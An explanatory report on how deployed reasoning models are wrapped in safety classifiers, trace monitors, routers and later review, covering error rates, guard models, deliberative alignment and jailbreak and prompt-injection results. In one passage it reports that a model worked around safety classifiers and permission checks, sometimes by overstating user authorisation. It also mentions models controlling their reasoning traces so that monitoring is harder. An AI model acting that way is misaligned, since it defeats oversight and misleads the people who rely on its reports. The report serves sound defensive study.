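# Reasoning models in deployment and the safety classifiers around them

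## How a deployed reasoning model and its safety components fit together

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models through chat products and through programming interfaces (APIs), which let other firms build a model into their own software. The company usually surrounds the model with a safety stack, the components that detect, block, redirect or review risky use. Some of these components are language models themselves, and others are small statistical classifiers or lists of known illegal files. The stack also includes people who read flagged conversations.

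*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, describes separate classifiers as standard for the most capable models, because a model may never be safe to use as a simple text-in, text-out system without other safeguards. The two companies that have published most about their safety systems list similar components. OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Both companies' measures are aimed mainly at misuse by people, especially for cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

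### From language model to reasoning model

Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no tendency to help. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

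Instruction tuning makes the model treat a request as a task to carry out. Developers continue the training on requests paired with good responses, and then usually on judgements, from people or from another model that applies written principles, about which of two responses is better. Refusal training uses the same methods, with examples that include harmful requests and preferred responses that decline them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one of the company's large models, gives the aim of this phase as an assistant whose behaviour matches a written constitution.

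Reasoning training builds on the model's earlier training. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics and coding, and let it write at length before answering. They reward the attempts that end in a correct answer, so nobody has to write out the ideal steps. Over many rounds, this strengthens the writing habits that lead to correct answers, such as splitting a problem up, checking a result, or dropping an approach that has stalled.

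The text that a reasoning model produces before its answer is called its reasoning trace. The model generates the trace one token at a time, like any other output, and each token depends on everything before it, so the trace shapes the answer. Companies often hide the trace from users or show only a summary. Safety teams have reason to check the trace as well as the answer, because a harmful plan may appear in the trace first, and because the trace can contain harmful details that the answer leaves out.

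It is uncertain how far a safety team can trust the trace, because training rewards the answer and doesn't require the written steps to match the computation that produced it. Two disclosures from September 2026 suggest that the problem is growing. Gonzales (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI had acknowledged its new model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own trace, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A suspicious trace is still useful information, but safety teams can't treat a clean one as proof that the model behaved well.

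### The path of one request

Suppose a security consultant uses an app that another firm built on a reasoning model, and asks it to list the weaknesses in a client's source code. Systems differ between companies and products, so the request's path below is a composite of what OpenAI, Anthropic and several research papers describe.

| Component | What it has to go on | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
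| Account check | Identity, organisation, past flags, vetting status | Admit or refuse the user; relax other checks |
| Input classifier | The request, sometimes with earlier turns | Block, add instructions, hold for more checks, log |
| Router | The request and any flag on it | Choose which model answers |
| Answering model | Standing instructions, conversation, tool results | Answer, answer in part, decline |
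| Trace monitor | The reasoning trace | Log, escalate, stop the run |
| Tool check | The proposed action, or the text a tool returns | Allow, block, ask for confirmation |
| Output classifier | The answer alone | Withhold it or cut it off |
| Exchange classifier | The answer together with its request | Withhold it, cut it off, redirect the request |
| Later review | Stored exchanges across conversations and accounts | Warn, ban, pass to a human investigator |

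The account check comes first because a legitimate request and a malicious one can be worded the same way. Anthropic classes penetration testing, meaning authorised attempts to break into a system, as high-risk dual use, and observes that whether it is harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only text cannot establish either fact, so the company has to do so elsewhere. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a manual procedure in which staff examine an organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with company policy and its information security. Users who pass can use models whose output the real-time classifiers do not restrict.

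The model's provider deals with the app's developer and may know nothing about the consultant. To distinguish individual users, OpenAI's developer documentation recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to every request. This is a stable code for each end user, scrambled so that it carries no personal information. It allows OpenAI to block one person rather than the whole organisation. If an organisation does not use identifiers, repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 lead to errors and a warning email, and the organisation loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. The documentation adds that OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which makes a mistaken block much more serious than a mistaken refusal.

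Next, input classifiers check the request. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation, and several can run at once while a conversation is under way. Anthropic also compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with a database of known child sexual abuse images. This simpler method is precise and takes little compute, but it cannot detect images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI (2025) likewise combines automated classifiers for text, images and audio with human review.

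An input classifier can act before the model has produced anything. In OpenAI's image generator, for example, a monitor checks all the text and pictures going into the tool, and if any of it violates policy, the tool doesn't run. But an input classifier has to assess a request before there is an answer to check. Blocking on such limited evidence is often too harsh, and companies have milder options. When a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, to steer the response. OpenAI can hold the answer back while it runs further checks, then either release it or stop the request before any of the answer is shown.

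Some products have a router, which chooses the model that will answer each request. Routers are usually used to save money, because many requests do not need the most expensive model. They can also be used for safety, by sending a request to a fallback model. For example, when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

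The answering model then receives the system prompt, the conversation and any tool results as one long run of text. It ordinarily has no access to the account record. The model's training to refuse harmful requests applies at this stage. Unlike a filter, which can mostly only pass or stop a request, the model can help with the harmless part and leave out the rest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, even though it was more capable than its predecessors on most tests.

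To do the consultant's job, the model has to open files and perhaps search the web. Every result enters its context after the input classifier has checked the original request, so a stack that screens only that request leaves most of what the agent reads unscreened. Someone can plant a sentence in a file to redirect the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) attribute this weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. They add that a detector tested only on chat messages may encounter quite different material in tool outputs.

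One way to protect a safety check from planted text is to limit what it reads. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) proposes a judge that approves or rejects actions based only on the type of action, a risk score and the name of the tool. Planted text cannot sway the judge because the judge never receives it, but the judge also misses any danger that those three fields don't record.

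A model with tools can also act on the checks themselves. In internal monitoring, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. They are more reassuring about the model's motives than about the reliability of the checks, because the model was pursuing the user's task rather than an independent goal.

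An output classifier checks the model's answer alone, while an exchange classifier checks it together with the request. The request provides useful context. A page of temperatures and waiting times might concern bread, paint or something dangerous, and you can often tell which only from the request. Because chat products display words as the model writes them, both classifiers must either evaluate an unfinished answer or make the user wait. Images are easier to check because OpenAI's monitor can inspect the finished image before anyone sees it.

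Reading all this text is expensive. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists delay and computing cost as the main drawbacks of monitors that read text. This expense explains the interest in cascades, where a check that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more, and in activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal states.

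Later review begins after the consultant has received an answer, a refusal, an error message or a reply from a weaker model. It cannot take back what the user has already read, but Anthropic notes that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they do not face the same limits on speed and computation. Reviewers can also look across conversations. In a method Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, a system summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns in an account, such as an influence campaign whose separate posts look innocent. In its report, Anthropic expects a would-be weapon maker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a ban on the third day could still interrupt the project. It concedes that its protection is lower against threats that need only one good answer.

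By November 2026 this kind of monitoring covered most of OpenAI's internal and external use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It depends entirely on somebody keeping a record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from September 2026, describes how a single internal setting disabled two seemingly separate layers, the blocking of flagged contractor traffic and the logging. Reviewers could find the flagged conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

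### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier usually computes a score rather than returning a plain yes or no, and the company picks a threshold at or above which the score counts as a flag. In the notation of *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, an input x receives a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the system flags it when s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold.

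The classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Lowering the threshold τ catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors. A common procedure is to decide how many false positives are tolerable and set the threshold accordingly. The transport paper requires that the probability of a flag, given a harmless input, stay at or below α, with α set to 0.03. The resulting threshold then determines the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches.

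Some companies deliberately accept more false positives. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it widened this margin for Fable 5.

A classifier score of 0.9 usually does not mean a 90% chance of harm. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier findings that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident. They also stress that a classifier can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones on average while still scoring many harmful ones below a strict threshold.

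Safety classifiers can miss many harmful requests. An early design from the work behind *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) used a classifier to decide which prompts needed extra protection, so that the protection would not affect ordinary users. On 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, the classifier labelled 116 (39%) as safe, and those went to the model with no defence. The final design applies the protection to every request.

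False positives can be a serious problem when traffic is high, even with a classifier that is excellent by most standards. For example, if a product handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones will flag about 5,000 harmless exchanges.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
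| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 5,095 flags, 95 (1.9%) are correct, and the other 5,000 stop people who have done nothing wrong.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), r the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct equals

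rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

With b at one in 100,000, the harmless term dominates the calculation. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95 would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it, to 3.7%. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could raise only about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless exchanges. At the 3% false-positive ceiling in the transport paper, the same traffic would produce about 300,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 3,200 would be correct.

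On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, more than 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. The difference comes entirely from the mix of prompts. Akinrele and Gowda criticize much of the academic literature on this point, arguing that harmless prompts often dominate real traffic and that even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. They also found that the best detector changed from one test setting to another, so a ranking on one benchmark is a poor guide to which classifier to deploy.

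Whether 1.9% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. Five thousand mistaken refusals in 10 million exchanges is a small nuisance overall, but the same number of mistaken bans would be a scandal. Having a person review every flag, at five minutes each, would take about 425 hours. These are good reasons to use graded responses, starting with a delay or a second check and penalizing accounts only after a pattern has formed.

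Patterns of flags on an account help identify misuse, but only to a limited extent. At the assumed rate, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 harmless messages gets half a false flag on average, so ten flags on one account would stand out. But false positives are concentrated among people whose work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect. Anthropic counts the reverse engineering of malware as benign, yet expects its classifiers to sometimes block it as part of the safety margin. An analyst who does this work all day could get ten flags within a week, so a person or a better model still has to read the conversations.

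The Next Web reports that after the contractor episode, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for harmful biological content. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many of the flags were not strictly errors, since red-teamers do ask for harmful content, but they still weren't evidence of a crime.

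### The single-model assumption

"Single-model assumption" here means relying on one model to answer safely, to check itself, or to represent the whole product in tests. A company can avoid one of these mistakes while making another.

The simplest safety designs assume that the answering model can prevent its own harmful outputs. Refusal training with no other safeguards is the obvious example, and self-review is a less obvious one. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* describes a self-review step in which the model rereads its answer in a fresh context, with an instruction to look for harm. If it finds any, a refusal replaces the answer. The defence's effectiveness differed sharply between the two models tested, as one would expect when the review depends on the ability of the model being reviewed.

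There is still a reasonable case for having a model check itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that asks Claude for a short safety assessment of the conversation after each response. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text, and the assessments improve as the models do. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% figure measures agreement with that classifier, not the share of all harm caught. In the example above, a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms, which is tolerable for sorting cases but far too many for automatic bans. Anthropic uses the method as an additional layer. Relying on it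 alone would be a mistake, because whatever leads a model to give a harmful answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

Safety checks add less protection if they share the weaknesses of the model they guard. This may apply to Anthropic's classifiers, which are themselves Claude models. If two checks each miss 5% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.25%. If they miss the same requests, the second check adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 5%. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* multiplies the layers' failure rates as if they were independent, but acknowledges that the failures may be correlated in practice. A related model may well catch what the deployed model misses if it is fine-tuned for a narrow task and given different text, but only measurement can show whether it does.

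A test of a model under one set of safeguards may not show how a product with different safeguards behaves. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and differ only in their safeguards. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Tests of Mythos indicate what the model can do, while tests of Fable indicate what the public can get from it, so Anthropic states which one it used in each part of its evaluation. The system prompt also affects the results. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's claude.ai website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a developer who uses the same weights through an API without those instructions has a somewhat different product.

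Public rankings can cause the same confusion. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index, published on December 1, that scores how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including under common adversarial techniques. The index is useful for choosing a model, but a refusal can come from the model's training or from a filter in front of it, and a buyer who plans to run the model behind different filters needs to know which. A refusal score also doesn't measure account bans or later review, which work over many conversations. Protection can also vary widely within a single company. While Anthropic's contractors were chatting with the biology filters off, no test of the public product would have shown how well their route was protected.

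## Safety trained into the model, with a filter beside it (2022 to 2025)

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers had two main ways to keep a language model from giving users harmful text. They could train the model to refuse, or they could send the text to a moderation service, a classifier run by another company, and block whatever scored too high. Today's safety stacks grew out of these two methods.

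### Refusals and moderation services

OpenAI's refusal training, used up to its o3 model, taught models to comply fully with acceptable requests and flatly refuse all others. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, considers this approach reasonable for early models such as the first GPT-4 but shows that it can be brittle. The researchers gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. A model trained this way learns to judge intent from wording, which a malicious user can easily change.

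Moderation services grew out of the older problem of policing what people post online. Google's Perspective API scored comments for toxicity, insults and threats. Microsoft's Azure service rated the severity of text or images in four categories, and OpenAI's service returned a probability for each of eleven categories. In its guidance for developers, Google recommended classifiers on both inputs and outputs, even for a model with safety training. It also warned that classifiers pick up biases from their training data. At its launch, Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups, because such comments are more often abusive.

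A firm whose policy no existing service covered could train its own classifier with fairly little data. Google's example was a hate-speech detector built on Gemma, its family of small open models. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.80 with 200 training examples and 0.84 with 800. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, and a perfect score is 1. But a classifier like this handles only one kind of content, and the firm has to retrain it when the policy changes.

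### How Llama Guard turned a language model into a filter

Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that moderation services were a poor fit for chatbots. The services did not distinguish a user's request from a model's reply, their policies were fixed, customers could not retrain them, and the underlying models were small. The team instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to label conversations as safe or unsafe, and released its weights for anyone to run or modify. This made it a guard model, as this report uses the term.

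To check a message, the developer's software assembles a prompt for Llama Guard. The prompt begins with an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It then lists numbered categories of harm with a description of each, followed by the conversation and the required format for the verdict. Meta's own list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and the planning of other crimes.

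Llama Guard replies with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. Each of the two words is a single token in the model's vocabulary. Since a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software can read off a score without any extra machinery:

s(x) = P(first token is "unsafe" | prompt x).

If the guard model gives a message a score of 0.7, a company with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and one with a threshold of 0.9 lets it through. The same model can therefore serve a children's homework app and a crime novelist's writing tool, with different thresholds and category descriptions.

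This flexibility depends on the model reading the categories in its prompt rather than memorising the usual six. To prevent memorisation, Inan and colleagues shuffled the category numbering and removed categories at random from the training prompts. When they removed the ones that an example violated, they changed its correct label to "safe".

Meta's red team hand-labelled 13,997 prompts with responses for training and testing. Of these, 3,915 were about criminal planning, but only 166 were about weapons and 89 about self-harm. The results below use the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful items caught.

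| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favour Llama Guard because the test used its categories and labellers. Perspective, for example, has no category for weapons. OpenAI's test set favours OpenAI's service in the same way, but Llama Guard scored almost as well, and scored higher (0.872) when the prompt included a few examples for each category. ToxicChat is probably the fairest test because it comes from real chatbot conversations and none of the three systems had trained on it. All three did much worse on it. Precision would also be lower in real traffic, where harmful prompts are rarer than in Meta's data, in which they made up about half.

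Inan and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was in English and that Llama Guard might itself be open to prompt injection.

The original Llama Guard is now mostly of historical interest. Meta released Llama Guard 2 and 3 in 2024 and Llama Guard 4 in 2025. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) still used Llama Guard 3 as its safety judge, citing evidence that this version classified responses better than its predecessor or GPT-4. Other successors include Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which the company trained from written rules, and guard models that reason about a policy before giving a label.

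### Deliberative alignment

Guard models received their policy in the prompt, but the answering model usually was never given one. Developers used written rules to decide which training responses were good, and the model had to infer those rules from the resulting labels alone. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), this used the data inefficiently and produced poor decision boundaries. OpenAI also attributed safety failures to models having to answer immediately, without reasoning through borderline cases.

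Reasoning models had that time, and in December 2024 OpenAI described the four training steps that taught its o-series models to use it.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a model safety-related requests, with the relevant rules in the system prompt, and collects the reasoning traces and answers. Another model, which also has the rules, filters out bad examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts.
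3. It fine-tunes the reasoning model on the remaining examples. Each one now shows a request without the rules, followed by a trace that refers to them, so the model learns both what the rules are and how to apply them.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning further. A reward model with access to the rules scores the results.

Deleting the rules in the second step forces the model to learn them. A company could instead put its whole policy into every prompt, but Pathmanathan and Huang point out that this takes time and that the model may still miss the relevant passage. People still have to write the rules, but they don't have to write or label the example answers.

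In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking which payment method to use for their adult website so that the police can't trace them. The o1 model decodes the message in its reasoning trace, recognises the attempt to trick it, considers the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. A classifier looking for suspicious words in the encoded message might not have found any.

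OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting the jailbreak prompts in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and at answering the questions in XSTest, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. A model can do well on StrongREJECT by refusing nearly everything, or on XSTest by refusing nearly nothing, so the improvement on both is good evidence that the method helped.

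The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, agreed that the method worked well for enforcing a content policy. But thezvi noted that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models that did not deliberate, and expected new ones to target the reasoning. Thezvi also objected that a model judges the outputs during training without human feedback, which could entrench any mistake in the starting model. OpenAI compares the finished model with human judgements, but thezvi doubted that this would catch much that older methods missed.

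Pathmanathan and Huang used open models to test a common variant of the method, in which a stronger reasoning model (the teacher) writes the traces and a weaker one (the student) learns from them. They used seven teachers and six students, the largest with 14 billion parameters. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students had learned how to respond safely but did so inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight responses to each harmful request and found many requests that a student answered unsafely on a single try but safely in more than half of the eight.

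Pathmanathan and Huang also compared the student's internal state at the end of each response with that of the same model before safety training. The two states were more alike when the response was unsafe, which suggests that the original behaviour had survived the training. Generating eight responses and picking the one whose state was least similar to the original model's reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores in mathematics and general knowledge by 8% and 11% respectively, and takes far more computation than generating one response.

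It is unclear how much of this applies to o1. The student models were small, and in OpenAI's own version a model can learn from its own traces, so there doesn't have to be a gap between teacher and student. The experiment also used Llama Guard 3 to filter the training data, supply the reward and judge the results, so a blind spot in Llama Guard 3 would have gone unnoticed at every stage.

The trace is another weak point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Guard* that open reasoning models could identify a malicious request at the start of their trace and still write harmful steps later. They suspect that training on simple refusals corrects the final answer without removing the tendency to follow the user's instructions while reasoning.

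To fix this, Wang and colleagues inserted a reminder to reconsider into the model's trace. A reminder at the start caused too many needless refusals, and one after the first sentence gave weaker protection. They instead placed it where the model moves from restating the request to working on it, which they detected using the model's attention, a measure of how strongly it draws on each earlier token. With the reminder there, an 8-billion-parameter model was safer without becoming much too cautious, and took about 9% longer to generate its output.

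### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment made the model better at deciding whether to refuse, but it still had to either comply or refuse. That choice works badly for dual-use requests, which a virologist and a would-be poisoner might both make. A general answer might be safe to give to both, but a detailed protocol would not be.

OpenAI's next method, safe completions, therefore trains the model to judge its answer more than the user's intent. OpenAI used it for all the GPT-5 models released in August 2025.

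The company first had to change its policy on illegal activity, under which the model refused anything that looked like a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new policy prohibits answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, for example, but not a procedure or help with troubleshooting. If the user states a harmful intention, the model should withhold even information that the policy otherwise allows.

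The training builds on deliberative alignment. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a restricted answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. The bigger change is in reinforcement learning, where two reward models score each response. One gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

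r = h × s.

The helpfulness score counts both doing what the user asked and helping indirectly, such as by offering a safer way to reach the user's goal. The invented scores below show how the formula would treat three responses to a borderline request.

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
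| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, so a completely unsafe response earns zero however helpful it is. If OpenAI added the scores instead, a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe response would earn 1 out of a possible 2.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The safety gains were larger in this comparison, 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many ways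 besides their safety training.

Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so much of the gain may come from politer and more informative refusals. Those refusals are an improvement, but they don't show that the model did more of what those users asked.

The evidence on severity is stronger. Yuan and colleagues tested o3 and the newer GPT-5 Thinking on 620 prompts related to biological risks and looked at how harmful the unsafe answers were. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

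OpenAI's own models gave most of these grades. As a check, the company had three to five outside reviewers, who did not see its policy, compare answers to each of 2,000 prompts it had chosen from a sensitive area. In the controlled pair, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

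Other researchers have been moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model still refuses the same requests but gives more explanation and constructive help.

### Current results for GPT-6

By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company was testing trained-in safety on much harder material. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for the model without the classifiers and other safeguards around it. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across the main safety evaluations. These include conversations that OpenAI picked because its existing models had handled them badly, so the failure rates don't show how often Astra fails in ordinary traffic.

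The jailbreak tests include a fixed set of prompts that other models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which reduces the risk that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. In a harder test, an attacker adapts over several turns and gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

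On prompt injection through web pages, files and other outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The share that succeed fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a reduction of about 94%. Even so, repeated attempts add up. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 100 attacks, this gives about a 98% chance of at least one success at the older success rate and 19% at Astra's. Real attacks aren't independent, since an attack that fails once often fails again and a clever attacker learns from each failure. The calculation still shows why a model with a very low average attack success rate may need further protection against someone who can keep trying.

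In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting in deployment because most people use the models that way. This makes sense for methods that rely on thinking before answering, since results from long deliberation could look better than what most users get. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk, so the trained-in safeguard depends partly on information from outside the conversation.

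### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

Companies rarely publish results from the same safety test run with and without their outer filter. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for R1, a reasoning model whose weights it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, is the peer-reviewed account.

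DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the answer to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without R1's reasoning training, along with eleven written safety standards. V3 lists any standards the answer breaks, and the system then decides whether to retract the exchange. The design resembles Llama Guard in putting the policy in the prompt, but it uses a general-purpose model as the judge. The keyword list saves money by keeping most traffic away from V3, but V3 never reviews a harmful exchange if the user's message contains none of the listed words.

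DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English on discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. It then combined questions from this set with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak instructions. GPT-4o labeled each response safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched human labels in more than 95% of the cases DeepSeek sampled. The table gives percentages of all responses.

| System | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
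|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |

R1 gave unsafe responses to about six in seven jailbreak prompts without the filter and about one in 23 with it. R1 was much easier to manipulate than V3, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. Reasoning ability evidently did not make R1 safer by itself. Guo and colleagues warn that it can increase the danger, because a harmful plan from a model that reasons well is more likely to work.

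The filter was less effective on plain questions, where it removed about two-thirds of the unsafe responses. The share of safe and relevant answers fell from 69.2% for R1 alone to 64.2% for R1 with risk control, so the filter also replaced some good answers with refusals.

On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1's safety score rose from 35.0 to 89.3 with risk control. DeepSeek attributes the lower score largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so 35.0 is a poor measure of how readily R1 helps with violence. Without risk control, hiding R1's reasoning trace raised the score to 58.0, a large gain with no change to the model. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that harmful material can appear in the trace.

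The filter raised R1's average across six public benchmarks from 85.9 to 95.0. Essentially all of that increase comes from HarmBench, because it is the only one of the six for which DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without the filter. DeepSeek gives only one score for XSTest, which contains the harmless questions, so these results don't show how often the filter blocks such questions.

DeepSeek tested o1 and Claude as complete services, with any filters their makers had added, so the fair comparison is with filtered R1. Filtered R1 had a slightly lower unsafe rate than either on plain questions and a much lower one on jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues rate R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with GPT-4o, and the filtered service as superior. Neither rating reflects R1's unsafe rate on jailbreaks without the filter, which was nearly three times GPT-4o's 30.4%.

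Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. DeepSeek advises developers to build a comparable system, but they are not required to.

### Is a well-trained model enough?

In its simplest form, the single-model assumption is that the answering model can be trusted to answer safely without outside checks. The case for it is stronger than the R1 results suggest.

A model trained to answer safely can draw on the whole conversation as it writes and leave out only the dangerous part of an answer. Guard models can also read the conversation, but they don't rewrite the answer. Trained-in safety needs no second model, so users don't have to wait for a separate check. This advantage is smaller for reasoning models, which use tokens to reason about the rules. The training also stays in the weights when someone runs an open model on their own computer, although Guo and colleagues note that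 further fine-tuning can undo it.

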